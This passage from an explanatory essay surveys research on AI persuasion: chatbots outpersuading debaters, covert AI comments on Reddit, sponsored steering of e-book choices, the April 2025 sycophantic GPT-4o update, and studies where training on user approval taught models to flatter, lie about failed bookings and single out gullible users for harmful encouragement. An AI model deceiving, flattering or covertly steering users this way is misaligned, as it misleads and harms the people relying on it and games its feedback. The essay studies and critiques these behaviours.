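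That study compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. The chatbots beat 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, and professional charity canvassers by 5.9. After eight hours of coaching on the system that had beaten them, the debaters were still 4.1 points behind. They matched the AI only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person. Without this limit, its replies averaged 294 words and began to arrive within a second, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. It also made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 when limited. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims.

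Getting people to act may work differently from changing their attitudes. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots urge participants to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Signing rose by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Giving people many facts about the issue was the best strategy for changing attitudes but the worst of eight for getting signatures. The chatbots mostly got signatures from people who already agreed with the petition.

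### Covert persuasion on Reddit and in ordinary use

In all of these experiments, researchers paid people to sit through an argument. Two other experiments tested persuasion on people in their everyday lives, with very different results.

Change My View is a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. In April 2025 its moderators revealed that researchers at the University of Zurich had spent four months posting more than a thousand undisclosed AI-written comments there, which the forum's rules ban. Some of the accounts posed as people with relevant experience, including a rape victim and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, the researchers first used another model to guess the original poster's age, sex, politics and other traits from their earlier posts.

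According to the researchers' draft, 18% of the personalised comments won a delta, as did 17% of the generic ones and 9% of those from a model trained to imitate the forum's successful comments. The rate for ordinary users was about 3%. Personal data again made almost no difference. The comparison with ordinary users is less reliable, because they chose which posts to answer and many may have put little effort into their replies.

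Reddit's chief lawyer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced legal demands. The researchers replied that they had read every comment before posting it and that asking for consent would have made the test unrealistic. But they had falsely told the model that the users had consented. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish.

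The other experiment tested what a company could do by quietly changing its chatbot's instructions. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and other unrelated matters, and the change was widely noticed. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a subtler change in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot, gave 3,160 American voters a month to get used to it, and then for eight weeks had it argue against some users' views on a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. They instructed it to raise the subject only where this seemed natural.

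The covert campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, an effect barely distinguishable from zero, while a single open conversation on the same subject moved another group's opinions by 0.36. In a hypothetical referendum, these effects would correspond to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points.

Lack of opportunity explains part of this. The chatbot found an opportunity to make its argument in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news to the site to prompt it. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who heard the assigned argument by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those it reached was about 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or 0.07 standard deviations, which is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark in a conversation about rent is a weak argument, and people who heard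 more of them were no more persuaded.

Users in the covert group were also slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it. A company would have to weigh the risk of losing users against a tiny change in opinion. Velez and colleagues point out that their instructions were deliberately restrained, and that a company could also train a model to be persuasive. Even so, the company would face a trade-off between pressing users harder and keeping the persuasion hidden.

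The Reddit comments probably did so much better because the forum's users had asked for counterarguments. Users didn't know that an AI had written the comments, but they knew the comments were meant to persuade them, and each comment could argue at length. Covert influence through a chatbot probably also works best when users raise the subject themselves. They rarely do so with politics but often do with shopping, where companies can make money by steering the answer.

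### Which of this is manipulation

Most of the open conversations were persuasion rather than manipulation. Participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), and they could argue back or stop listening. Persuasion by chatbots can also correct false beliefs. Velez and colleagues cite nine trials in which chatbot conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations.

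The false claims are harder to classify. A voter who changes their mind because of an invented statistic has been misled, but the researchers asked for facts and nobody intended the errors. Susser and colleagues' definition requires intention, so it would probably not count this as manipulation. Klenk's looser definition would, and it seems better here. Anyone who deploys a chatbot to change minds, knowing that it becomes less accurate as it becomes more persuasive, is careless about whether it gives people good reasons.

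The number of claims is also a problem, even when every claim is true. Persuasion is supposed to leave people able to assess what they hear, and nobody can assess 37 claims in a quarter of an hour. In the contest with the debaters, a persuader's share of false claims had almost no relation to whether people felt that their partner had made things up. A good lecturer also offers more facts than an audience can check, but the audience relies on her reputation and on the likelihood that someone would catch her lying. A private conversation with a chatbot offers less of this protection.

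Personality-matched advertisements have weaker effects but are closer to manipulation in form, because viewers cannot easily find out why they saw one version rather than another. *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits* calls the practice "arguably a manipulative tactic" when people are unaware of it. How objectionable it is depends largely on what the match exploits. Offering an introvert a quiet puzzle after a hard day is fairly innocent, but Matz and colleagues warn that advertisers could use the same technique to target people prone to gambling with casino advertisements.

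Disclosure does not always weaken persuasion. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025), targeted advertisements kept their advantage after a warning. By contrast, DiGiuseppe and Robison found in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) that telling people a chatbot was biased against their party made it less persuasive. Perhaps people are better at discounting an opponent's arguments than an advertisement that appeals to them.

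The Zurich researchers' comments were manipulation by nearly any definition. The researchers intended to change people's views, concealed who was speaking and invented personal histories to make the arguments more credible. The eight-week trial also used covert influence, but its participants had agreed to join a study and knew they might encounter persuasive material, whereas the people on Change My View had agreed only to argue with one another.

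## Paid recommendations inside chatbot answers

Shopping gives a chatbot opportunities for persuasion that were rare with politics in the eight-week trial. In 2026 OpenAI began selling advertisements that appear below ChatGPT's answers, and it promises that they do not affect those answers. Researchers have also tested a more worrying arrangement, in which the chatbot itself recommends sponsored products.

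### How advertising in ChatGPT works

OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a test that began in the United States on 9 February. Adults on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan see advertisements, while more expensive plans have none. Free users can switch advertisements off if they accept fewer messages a day. OpenAI excludes users who say they are under 18 or who its software predicts are under 18, and it keeps advertisements away from sensitive topics such as health and politics.

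Suppose Jonas asks ChatGPT where to stay for the wedding. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) explains that the advertising software turns his conversation into search queries and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent its content) and looks for matching advertisements. A language model trained for the purpose interprets the chat and proposes advertisements. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, adds that the system infers what a user wants from several turns of conversation. Unless Jonas turns personalisation off, it may also draw on his past chats, what ChatGPT's memory holds about him, and his responses to earlier advertisements. Advertisers see only totals, such as the number of clicks.

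An auction then decides between the candidates. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers, calls it a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction" and recommends a maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click. In the usual form of such an auction, the software multiplies each bid by a relevance score and charges the winner just enough to match the runner-up. If a hotel near the wedding bids $3 with a relevance score of 0.8, its total is 2.40, which beats the 2.00 of a luggage shop that bids $5 with a score of 0.4. The hotel pays 2.00 ÷ 0.8 = $2.50 if Jonas clicks. He sees its name, a picture and a short text below ChatGPT's reply, with a label that marks the hotel as a sponsor.

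OpenAI's central promise is that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you". The software that chooses ads runs separately from the software that writes replies. If the separation extends to training, the model that writes the replies is not rewarded for clicks and has no incentive to steer Jonas towards the hotel.

Outsiders cannot easily check whether OpenAI keeps advertising separate from ChatGPT's answers, and the separation could weaken without anyone at OpenAI intending it. If OpenAI compared versions of ChatGPT by total revenue, for example, it would favour versions whose answers happened to lead to more clicks on advertisements, much as selection favoured unintended behaviour in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. There is no evidence that OpenAI does this.

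The promise about sensitive topics is hard to keep, even with good intentions. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, questions whether a language model could recognise every sensitive topic among billions of highly personal questions. For example, WeightWatchers advertises in ChatGPT, and a conversation about low-calorie recipes may look like one about cooking even when the user has an eating disorder.

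The business has grown quickly. On 31 August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced that advertising revenue had reached $1 billion a year on an annualized basis. On 21 October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that over 100,000 businesses had run campaigns, that ads covered 89 countries and that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives the number of countries as 83 and reports only 20,000 advertisers in late August.

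OpenAI is also trying out formats that go further than a box below the answer. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced picture advertisements that appear while ChatGPT is generating an image. In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a more important test, of "Sponsored Agents". Clicking an advertisement opens a conversation with an AI agent that the business sponsors, and the user can ask it about the product. *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험* ("ChatGPT ads go beyond banners to conversation"; 최, 2026) reports that OpenAI labels this conversation as advertising, keeps it apart from the user's earlier chat and has limited the test to some American advertisers. OpenAI is also adding a feature that adapts an advertisement's wording to the conversation.

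Other companies have made different choices, which *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) compared in May. Microsoft shows advertisements in its Copilot chatbot, separate from the reply, and Google sells them in its AI search results. Meta uses people's conversations with its AI to choose advertisements elsewhere on its platforms, but had not disclosed any paid placement inside the chats. Anthropic has promised that its chatbot, Claude, will carry no advertisements or unrequested product placements. The paper found no publicly documented system in which advertisers openly bid to insert material into the text of an answer.

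### The e-book experiments

The best evidence of what such insertions could do comes from a Princeton University experiment, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). The researchers had 2,012 American e-book readers choose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles and told them they would receive it. Some participants used an ordinary search page. The rest chatted with one of five language models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and the Chinese models DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235b.

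The software picked one in five of the displayed books at random to be "sponsored", without telling most participants. People choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. In the chats, each time the model searched the catalogue for the user, it got back five books, one of them sponsored. The table shows what the software or the model did with the sponsored books, and the results.

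| Condition | Treatment of sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Listed first, without a label | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat with placement | Shown first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with persuasion | Model instructed to steer users towards them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat with persuasion and disclosure | The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
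| Chat with hidden persuasion | Model instructed to steer users without their noticing | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference by itself, and the gap of 4.4 percentage points between search and chat with placement could easily be due to chance. Instructing the model to persuade people added 34 points. Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the five models, so the ability to persuade does not seem to depend on how one company trained its chatbot. Models that had to hide their purpose were less effective, but people still chose sponsored books nearly twice as often as on the search page.

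The low detection score in the condition with undisclosed persuasion mostly reflects participants who did not suspect anything. After the task, participants reported whether they had noticed any bias or steering, and those who had then named the books they thought the system had favoured. The score is the share of those books that were sponsored, with zero for anyone who had noticed nothing. In this condition, only 22.3% reported any bias, but the books they named were sponsored 80% of the time.

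The score of 35.1% with disclosure is more surprising, since these participants had read a warning and seen the labels. Salvi and colleagues suggest people did not connect the labels with the question about bias. Some may have thought an openly labelled promotion was not bias, in which case the score understates how many knew about the sponsorship.

These experiments show what language models can do when someone instructs them to sell. The results don't describe ChatGPT, where OpenAI places labelled advertisements beside the answers and says the advertisements do not influence the answers. The condition closest to ChatGPT's advertising, chat with placement, had only a small effect, and it still differed because the sponsored books were unlabelled and part of the chatbot's own recommendations.

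### Selling by faint praise

Salvi and colleagues also examined how the models persuaded people. Suppose someone asks for a spy novel. A model might describe the sponsored one as gripping and just right for someone who enjoys Cold War stories, another as "a spy novel set in Berlin", and a third as slow to start.

The researchers listed eleven such techniques and had three language models look for them in 1,207 conversations, counting a technique only if all three found it. Superlatives and emotional language were 96 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than of unsponsored ones, and links to the reader's own tastes were 65 points more common. Descriptions of unsponsored books more often included caveats and warnings, by 55 points, and were more often flat and minimal, by 42 points. Demonstrably false praise was rare.

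To see which techniques went with success, the researchers fitted an equation to the conversations. Leaving out terms for the condition and the model, it has the form

chance of choosing a sponsored book = α + β₁Δ₁ + β₂Δ₂ + … + β₁₁Δ₁₁

Each Δ measures how unevenly the model used one technique in a given conversation. For caveats, it is 0 if sponsored and unsponsored books got them equally often, and 1 if every unsponsored book got one and no sponsored book did. Each β is the increase, in percentage points, in the chance of a sponsored choice as Δ goes from 0 to 1. It was 20.9 for caveats, 18.9 for flat descriptions and 11.8 for links to the reader's tastes. Sponsored choices were thus most likely when the model talked down the alternatives or barely described them.

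Superlatives had no significant association with success, but this doesn't show that praise is ineffective, because the models praised nearly every sponsored book and left hardly any conversations without praise for comparison. The other figures don't prove cause and effect, because the models chose their techniques in response to the user. For example, if a reader had already shown little interest in two of the books, the model might have added more caveats about them.

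The hidden-persuasion condition gives some further support. Models told to avoid notice described the unsponsored books much more fully, and the gap in flat descriptions shrank from 42 points to 8. Changes in the eleven techniques account for 57% of the difference in success between persuasion with and without that instruction.

Like Mara's air-crash stories, a caveat about a slow first chapter can be true and still mislead if the model mentions faults only in books that nobody sponsored. A "Sponsored" label on the promoted book would not reveal this, because the model steers readers partly through what it writes about the other books.

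### Did the readers mind?

The strongest evidence against an alarming reading of the experiments is that the share of participants who kept the book they chose did not differ significantly between conditions. After choosing, they could keep the book or take a $1 bonus instead, and between 30.3% and 38.7% kept it, depending on the condition. If the models had persuaded people to choose books they didn't want, more of them should have taken the dollar.

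Salvi and colleagues then told participants which books were sponsored and let them choose again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion conditions, by 3.2 points in chat with placement, and by a statistically insignificant 1.2 points on the search page. Only about a third had kept their book at first, so a 5-point fall means that, on balance, roughly one keeper in seven changed their mind. The fall was just as large among people who had seen the labels throughout.

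Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models created "genuine conviction". That seems too strong. The books cost $7.40 on average, yet in every condition most participants preferred a dollar, so they can't have cared much about what they had picked. People who chatted were more satisfied with the experience than people who searched, but no more confident that the book suited them or more likely to expect to read it. The stakes were also low because the sponsored book was usually one that matched the reader's request about as well as its neighbours. (Whether endorsing a choice afterwards makes it one's own is a separate question.)

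*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes tests by Wu and colleagues in which instructions gently favoured a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. Most of the 23 leading models tested recommended the sponsored flight. The paper also tested, on 12 models, short requests that users could add to defend themselves. The most effective request cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. This is encouraging, but users have to know or suspect that they need the defence.

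Salvi and colleagues acknowledge four limits. The task was simpler than real shopping, where people weigh a purchase against its cost. It covered only e-books. It lasted only one session, and repeated use might build either trust or suspicion. The software assigned sponsorship at random, whereas a real advertiser would promote books to the readers most likely to want them and might do even better. The researchers also asked participants not to look up the books online. This made the experiment cleaner but removed an obvious protection, since many people would read reviews before booking a hotel, for example.

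### What a label can do

Disclosure is the usual remedy for hidden advertising, but the results of the e-book experiments are discouraging. The warning and labels together reduced the share of sponsored choices by only 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Given the standard errors, the true effect could have been anything from a reduction of about 12 points to an increase of about one. The comparison is also less reliable because Salvi and colleagues recruited the group with labels in February, about three weeks after the group without them. But even a reduction of 12 points would have left people choosing sponsored books about twice as often as on the search page.

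*GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), an earlier experiment at the University of Michigan, found that people often overlook disclosures. The team built a chatbot that wove advertisements into its answers. For each conversation, a language model picked a topic from a list and used the user's messages to write a profile of their likely age, interests and personality. The software then chose a product at random from ten "bidders" for that topic, and the chatbot worked it into the reply. Someone who asked for general travel ideas might get a detailed itinerary for Japan because the software had picked a Japanese travel brand.

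In one study, 179 participants used a chatbot with no advertisements, with unlabelled advertisements, or with advertisements and a disclosure. Even with the disclosure, 49% did not notice any advertisements. Participants rated replies with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than replies without advertisements, although in tests, inserting advertisements made the chatbot very slightly worse at some tasks. Those who had the disclosure found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive. Once participants learned that the chatbot had been inserting advertisements, they called the practice manipulative.

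Few people clicked on the disclosure, but several asked the chatbot about its advertisements or how it made money. Tang and colleagues therefore suggest letting users control advertising and privacy through the conversation. That seems sensible if the chatbot answers honestly, but in the e-book experiment with labels, the models sometimes presented a book's sponsorship as a sign of its quality.

The Michigan study was small and measured what people thought of the chatbot, not what they bought. Still, its results are consistent with the Princeton finding that people can learn little from a label in plain view. Much of the problem may be the label's wording. "Sponsored" identifies a product that someone has paid to promote, but it doesn't indicate that the chatbot is arguing for that product.

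Labels that describe the chatbot's aim may work better. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) compared three groups of about 500 people who discussed public policy with a chatbot. One group saw no label, one saw a label identifying the chatbot as AI, and one learned that it was trying to persuade them. Disclosing the intent to persuade reduced persuasion. The AI label added little information, since 98% of the group without a label also recognised that they were talking to a chatbot. People's reports about labels are not very reliable, though, as almost 30% of the group without a label remembered seeing one.

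This result is hard to reconcile with Princeton's, because the warning there also told people that the chatbot would promote some products. Perhaps people resist more when a chatbot argues about politics than when it suggests a novel. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels disclosing that a chatbot flattered its users. The labels slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot and their wish to return to it, but they too had little effect on how far its advice swayed them. Disclosure seems worth having, but it is not a reliable way to cancel the effect of a model instructed to sell.

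### Evidence from real advertising

Experiments on working chatbots have mostly measured revenue. *AdsWorldEngine* (2026) reports a 20-day live test in Microsoft Copilot of a system that decides when to show advertisements and which ones to show. One component is designed to identify moments when an advertisement is unlikely to spoil the conversation. The system increased advertising revenue per thousand by 22% and the share of eligible conversations that carried advertisements by 74%. These figures do not measure whether people ended up with products that suited them.

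The available results for advertising in ChatGPT come from OpenAI and the companies that measure campaigns for it. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that WeightWatchers paid 15.3% less for each new customer credited to ChatGPT than for each one from its search advertising. As with the figures for targeted political advertising, some of those customers might have signed up anyway. Dose, a wellness brand, had a statistically significant increase in purchases, which is stronger evidence and suggests that the advertisements caused some sales. The Keyword reported that people clicked on fewer than one advertisement in a hundred. None of these results suggests that the advertisements influence users unusually strongly.

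OpenAI also reported in March that advertising had not affected its measures of consumer trust. This suggests that people don't mind the advertisements, but it can't show that answers remain independent. In the Princeton experiments, most people who were steered did not notice, and they were more satisfied than those who used the search page. A better check would be to ask the same questions from accounts with and without advertisements and compare the answers.

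Large field experiments on AI sales agents are practical. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) describes one that ran from May to September 2026 and randomly assigned visitors on 100 websites to AI shopping assistants that differed only in their underlying model. The assistants all introduced themselves as AI and had the same instructions and tools. A filter checked what they wrote about prices, discounts and shop policies. Researchers could use a similar design to test whether a more persuasive assistant leads to more returns and regretted purchases.

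The hidden persuasion in the e-book experiment fits Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation almost exactly. The researchers intended to influence people's choices, had the models conceal this, and exploited people's trust in what looked like impartial advice. Placing a labelled advertisement beside a ChatGPT answer does not by itself meet the definition, but OpenAI's software could meet it by using someone's past chats to target them when they are vulnerable.

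Sponsored Agents are harder to classify. Someone who clicks on a hotel's advertisement and then chats with the hotel's agent knows who is paying for the advice, just as a car dealer's customer does. But the agent may be instructed to persuade, so the e-book condition with disclosure is a better guide to its possible effects than the condition in which the chatbot only placed sponsored books first.

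## The flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025 and training on user approval

In April 2025 ChatGPT began flattering its users after OpenAI changed how it trained the underlying model. Nobody had told it to, unlike the models in the e-book experiments, which steered readers on researchers' instructions. Carroll and colleagues worry about influence that nobody chose, and the ChatGPT case is much closer to that. OpenAI has described in some detail how it happened.

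### The update and its withdrawal

The model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI had introduced in ChatGPT in May 2024 and updated several times since. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing a new version on 24 April and finished the next day. It expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it.

Users complained that ChatGPT had become obsequious, as *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts. This is usually called sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI found that the new version was also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions", which was a more serious problem than excessive compliments. Suppose Jonas had quarrelled with Mara and told this version that he was about to write to the whole family about her. It might have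 replied that his anger was justified and that sending the message took courage, whereas a sensible friend would have told him to sleep on it.

Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

### OpenAI's explanation

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It explained this in a second statement on 2 May. The reinforcement learning in the last stage of training uses several reward signals, for such things as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies.

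OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change looked beneficial alone, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". This was an early assessment, and outsiders can't measure how much difference the ratings made because they can't repeat the training without them.

The new version did well on standard sets of questions, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The small group seemed to like it. Only some of the expert testers who chat with each model before launch had doubts, because they felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched it and later admitted that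 this was "the wrong call".

The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had trained the model to improve. A model that won approval by flattery would have scored better on these ratings than a franker one. The testers' hunch was better evidence than it seemed because it did not depend on what users enjoyed.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before launches, to let behavioural problems block a launch even when metrics look good, and to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The last change may not help, because a chatbot, like the long-horizon recommenders, could raise long-term satisfaction by changing its users, for example by getting them used to its praise.

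### How approval turns into flattery

Suppose Jonas asks whether he was right to book his flight without telling Mara. The model drafts a frank reply, which tells him he should have spoken to her first, and a flattering one, which tells him he was only looking after himself. The main reward signal gives the frank reply 0.7 and the flattering one 0.5. But people in Jonas's position would give a thumbs-up to 40% of frank replies and 80% of flattering ones. If *w* is the share of the total score that comes from user ratings, the scores are

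frank reply: 0.7(1 − *w*) + 0.4*w* = 0.7 − 0.3*w*

flattering reply: 0.5(1 − *w*) + 0.8*w* = 0.5 + 0.3*w*

The frank reply has the higher total score as long as *w* is below one third. Above that, the flattering reply does, even though the frank one still scores higher on the main signal, so adding one useful signal can cancel the effect of another.

Repeated training can make flattery common even if each round favors it only slightly. If 10% of the model's replies are flattering at first, and each round of training raises the odds of flattery by a tenth, 43% will be flattering after 20 rounds.

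A thumbs-up does not show whether the answer helped Jonas or only pleased him. He also gives it before he has talked to Mara, so it cannot reflect how the advice turned out. If the model told him it had booked him a train ticket when the booking had failed, he would probably approve of that too.

Training on approval therefore creates an incentive to manipulate whenever some people would approve of a reply because it misled them or exploited a weakness. A recommender trained on clicks has a similar incentive, but it can only choose among existing items, whereas a chatbot can write whatever reply wins approval. The chatbot also doesn't need to plan months ahead or change anyone's preferences, because users already want reassurance.

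### Training on simulated users

Five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* how extreme the effects of training on user approval could be. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. In each round, the researchers collected conversations with the latest version of the model, then trained it towards the highest-rated ones and away from the lowest-rated.

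| Setting | The simulated user | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Badly wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking | Asks for a flight, for example, and cannot see that the booking tool has failed | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks |
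| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme with further training. This is not very surprising, since the researchers had designed the users to reward it. The advice setting was particularly artificial because users who took the harmful step always had a good experience, which led them to give higher ratings later.

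In the more important experiment, set in therapy conversations, Williams and colleagues gave a few users backgrounds suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Only these users rewarded harmful encouragement. The rest had backgrounds suggesting independence and rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from their backgrounds and give them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result also held when the backgrounds did not call the susceptible users gullible.

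A developer who read 50 of these conversations at random would come across one susceptible user on average. 2% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users would be 24 million people. But nobody knows how many real users would reward harmful replies this way, and the case for applying the result to real chatbots depends heavily on that number.

Williams and colleagues tried two kinds of fix. They first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, but this did little even when such examples made up 75% of the data. They then had GPT-4o-mini screen conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model instead learned to discourage people from booking at all, for example by answering a request for a flight to New York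 with a doubtful remark about the weather. Users are much less likely to notice that something is wrong with such a reply than with a lie about a booking.

When one way to get a good rating was blocked, the system switched to another, as in the test for intent described earlier. But the switch came from repeated training, so it doesn't show that the model itself was planning anything.

The model's written reasoning is only a little more informative. When Williams and colleagues had a trained model reason privately before replying, its reasoning nearly always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user, and quite often explicitly expressed willingness to deceive people for their own benefit. They call this "motivated reasoning" and warn that such text may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply.

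Harmful behaviour also increased in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, over three times as large as the Llama model. But no real person took part in any of the experiments. Williams and colleagues cite work by Wen and colleagues with human raters, in which training on ratings led models to convince people of wrong answers. Paid raters are harder to single out than users of a chatbot with a memory, because a model usually has no information about the person who will rate its reply, while the chatbot may have stored a great deal about its user.

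The April update was probably not manipulation as Susser and colleagues define it, because nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended to manipulate users. Klenk's broader account fits better, because the company was at least careless. It knew that sycophancy was a risk, had no launch test for it and overrode the testers who had doubts.

### What flattery does to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with real people. The researchers first measured how often 11 language models sided with the user, using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases. The Decoder describes a case in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park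 without bins. The top reply on Reddit was that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

The comparison is slightly unfair to the models because the researchers chose only posts where Reddit had judged against the poster. This set the human approval rate at zero, so anyone who sometimes disagreed with Reddit would have looked sycophantic by comparison. Still, the models disagreed with Reddit 51% of the time, which is a lot. They also endorsed the user's conduct in 47% of clear responses to statements about harmful acts, which included lying and forging a signature.

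These results also suggest that the April update exaggerated an existing tendency, because the study tested a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, according to its preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a conflict from Reddit and read a reply that approved or disapproved of their behavior. In the third, they recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were, on seven-point scales, after approval than after disapproval.

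| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply attributed to AI or a person | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

In the live chats, people who got approval were 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. In letters to the other person in the conflict, about 75% of participants who had met with disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had met with approval.

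People nevertheless rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would return with similar questions. They also had more trust in the flattering model's competence and honesty. A thumbs-up button would pick up these reactions, so a company that trained on them would be rewarding replies that made people less willing to make amends.

Cheng and colleagues also found that a warm, friendly style had no effect on how far a reply swayed people's judgement. Telling people that the reply came from an AI made them trust it less but didn't change how far it swayed them. Participants often described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair", and the influence was stronger among those who thought their adviser objective. Jonas would know that he was talking to a machine, but not that it would have sided with Mara if she had asked first. The influence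 is covert in the relevant sense, because people who want an outside opinion can't easily tell that the chatbot is repeating their own.

The experiments had no neutral chatbot for comparison. According to the preprint, the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. Some of the difference must come from the disapproving chatbot, which may have made people feel guiltier than they should. This matters most in the live chats, where nobody knew who was at fault and some participants may have been right not to apologise. The researchers tried neutral replies but found that people often took them as approval.

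The experiments also measured people's intentions after a single conversation, so they do not show whether anyone lost a friend. But a chatbot that approves of whatever the user has done is a bad adviser even when it is right about who was at fault, because its approval doesn't help the user tell whether they acted well.

### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

Some lawsuits allege far worse harm, though the plaintiffs have yet to prove their claims at trial. The Daily Journal reported in *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) that a San Francisco judge had ordered the coordination of 13 cases against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) puts the number at 12. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts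 and gave people information about how to harm themselves, and that OpenAI rushed a "sycophantic design" to market without enough testing. At least five of the suits concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT convinced him he was a "warrior with divine purpose". A separate suit alleges that the chatbot validated his belief that she was spying on him. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that OpenAI tried and failed to stop that suit.

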